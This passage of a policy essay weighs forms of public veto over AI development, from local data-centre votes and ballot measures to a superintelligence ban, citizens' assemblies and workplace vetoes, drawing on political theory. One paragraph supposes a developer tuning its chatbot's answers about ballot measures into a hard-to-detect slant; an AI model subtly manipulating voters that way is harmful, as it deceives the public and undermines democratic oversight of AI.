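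Some developers withdrew data center projects before a final vote. In the Chicago suburb of Hoffman Estates, a developer dropped its rezoning request shortly before the village board was due to decide. NPR Illinois' *Developer withdraws rezoning request for controversial data center in Hoffman Estates* (2026) reports that residents had packed a three-hour hearing and that the planning commission had voted 4–2 against the request. In Citrus County, Florida, a developer withdrew its proposal before the hearings, after the county imposed a moratorium on future projects (Espy, 2026, *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*).

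These withdrawals show that developers will back down before a veto is used. But elected boards held these vetoes, not the voters themselves. Officials who refuse a project may be worried about the next election, though the recalls in Piqua came too late to explain what happened in Illinois or Florida that summer.

After the November results, an industry group responded to the votes already cast with a voluntary pledge to be more open with communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. Ohio may be a better test of an unused veto, because campaigners there want a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. If the legislature passes its own limits first, the threat of that vote will be a plausible reason.

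Data-centre votes are also a poor way to make AI safer, because voters worry about electricity bills, water and noise. A developer could pay for its own power plant, resolve the neighbours' other complaints and still skip safety tests on the model it trains at the data centre.

A company can often build somewhere else. Applied Digital, a data-centre company, first considered Fargo, North Dakota, but balked at the city's fees and moved to Harwood, a nearby town of about 800 people. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that construction began less than a month after residents heard of the plan in September 2025. The project was well under way by the time Harwood voted in November 2026, and about three-quarters of voters rejected the proposed limits, giving the industry its only victory.

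Suppose a developer has ten possible sites and each town has an 80 percent chance of refusing it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the developer will probably find a site. It may still lose time and money, and its odds get worse if towns copy one another. A statewide limit blocks many sites at once.

### Four questions for any public veto

More ambitious proposals would give the public power over the technology itself. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely. Other proposals would give decisions to a *citizens' assembly*, a group chosen by lottery that hears evidence and deliberates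 before voting. A third approach would let institutions such as schools, hospitals or workplaces refuse particular uses of AI.

The table compares these with the votes that already exist.

| Form of veto | Can its holders see the decision in time? | Who pays to call the vote? | Can the developer go elsewhere? | Can anyone reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local vote on a data centre | Yes, if the town announces the plan before building starts | Residents, often cheaply | Yes, to another town | The town can refuse a permit, but a finished building is hard to undo |
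| State measure on AI products | Yes for the law, much less for compliance | A campaign with millions to spend | Only by giving up the state's customers | Voters can change the law, but not recall published weights |
| Ban until the public consents | Only if someone monitors training | Whoever wants to lift the ban | Yes, unless other countries join | The ban can return, but perhaps too late |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes, if members get confidential documents | The government | Depends on the law behind it | Yes, if members decide before release |
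| Institutional veto over a use | Yes, if the institution has to approve it first | The institution | Yes, to other customers | Usually, by no longer using the product |

A referendum on each new model would fail the first and last of these tests. Swiss votes come months after parliament's decision, and in that time a developer may finish several models and use them internally without telling anyone. A vote against a release also comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights. A law could require developers to give notice and wait, but waiting most of a year would be a heavy burden, including for people who need the model to find and fix security flaws.

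Voters could instead set general rules in advance, for example that no company may publish the weights of a model that fails a certain safety test. Officials could then apply the rule in days. The public veto would depend on whether officials could detect violations and were willing to act on them.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that couldn't be lifted without the public's approval. This differs from a veto because the companies would have to pay for a campaign to win that approval. No such ban exists now, and the statement doesn't define the public buy-in needed to end one. If 55 percent of Americans were in favour of lifting the ban and 60 percent of Europeans were against, it is unclear whether it would end, or who would decide. A ban in one country would also leave developers free to work in another, and enforcing it would require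 something like the chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose.

A citizens' assembly could solve the problem of who pays, and its members could read confidential test results under oath, as jurors do. But such assemblies usually lack power. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and let others be weakened. Ireland's assembly had more influence on abortion because the government put the question to a referendum, which passed in 2018 with about 66 percent of the vote. For AI, a law could let an assembly call a referendum itself, without a signature drive.

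Institutional vetoes already work on a small scale. German employers need the agreement of their works council, a body elected by employees, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. Since 2019, San Francisco has barred its agencies from using facial recognition and required the city's elected board to approve other surveillance technology. Voters loosened that requirement for the police in 2024, so a popular vote can weaken a veto.

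Such institutions have staff, regular meetings and a specific proposal to decide on, which makes their refusal credible. They can protect patients or employees from a bad product, but they have little influence over whether a company trains a dangerous model. Even if a thousand hospitals refused to buy the model, the developer might still use it internally.

### Would voters know enough, and could companies buy the result?

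Few voters can judge whether a developer's safety tests are adequate, but they may not have to if they know who supports and who opposes a measure. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance measures. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters.

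That shortcut fails if voters can't tell who is behind a measure. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* describes reports that the first emails asking child-safety groups to support the merged California measure did not mention OpenAI. At least two groups left the coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it. Ordinary voters could miss this too if professional advocates could. Naming funders prominently on petitions and advertisements would help, but it would not show voters whether a measure endorsed by both a company and its critics was a good compromise.

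Industry spending is a serious danger, but the side that spends more doesn't always win. Opponents of data centres won nearly everywhere in November 2026 although the industry and its allies outspent them about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group's estimate in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In 2020, by contrast, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a successful California measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. Money would probably buy more influence in a campaign about a model's safeguards than in one about data centres, because people can check claims about a data centre against their own electricity bills but have no similar way to check claims about safeguards.

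AI may also make campaigns more persuasive. Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* that conversations with a chatbot had large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Their participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign has to get voters to start the conversation. Both sides can use chatbots, which may cancel out some of the effect.

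But that reply is less convincing when the measure concerns an AI developer. Millions of voters already ask the developer's chatbot questions, and its opponents have no comparable channel. A law could forbid developers from tuning their products' answers about measures that affect them. Researchers could check compliance by asking a public chatbot about the measure thousands of times and comparing its answers with those of competitors' chatbots. A small, persistent slant might still go undetected. A citizens' assembly would be less exposed to such a slant, because its members hear witnesses in person and question them together.

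### Is it enough that the company behaves well?

So far the case for a public veto has rested on whether it would change what developers do. Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) offer a different reason. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment without having to answer for it. Pettit calls this *domination*. The slave has to stay in the master's favour even if the master never interferes.

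Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, so a deterrence theorist would see no need for a public veto over a model like it. On Pettit's view, the public still had a complaint, because its safety depended on the goodwill of a few managers. Republican theorists like Pettit therefore want citizens to have their own power to check a company, even one that has behaved well.

Critics such as the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. On this view, a veto adds little if a company will almost certainly act responsibly. This is hard to apply to AI developers because outsiders have poor evidence about how likely a company is to act responsibly, and its managers, owners and incentives can all change.

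A public veto can also let some people dominate others. A majority in one town can block a project that a minority needs for work, and a wealthy suburb that organises well may push a data centre into a poorer area. Mother Jones reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. Pettit is wary of direct votes for similar reasons and puts more weight on people's ability to contest decisions, for instance in court.

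A right that people lack the means to use would not satisfy a republican either, because it leaves them as dependent as before. Harwood's campaigners needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. A statewide measure in California requires more than half a million, so OpenAI and Common Sense Media can credibly threaten a vote, but most of the people the law would protect cannot.
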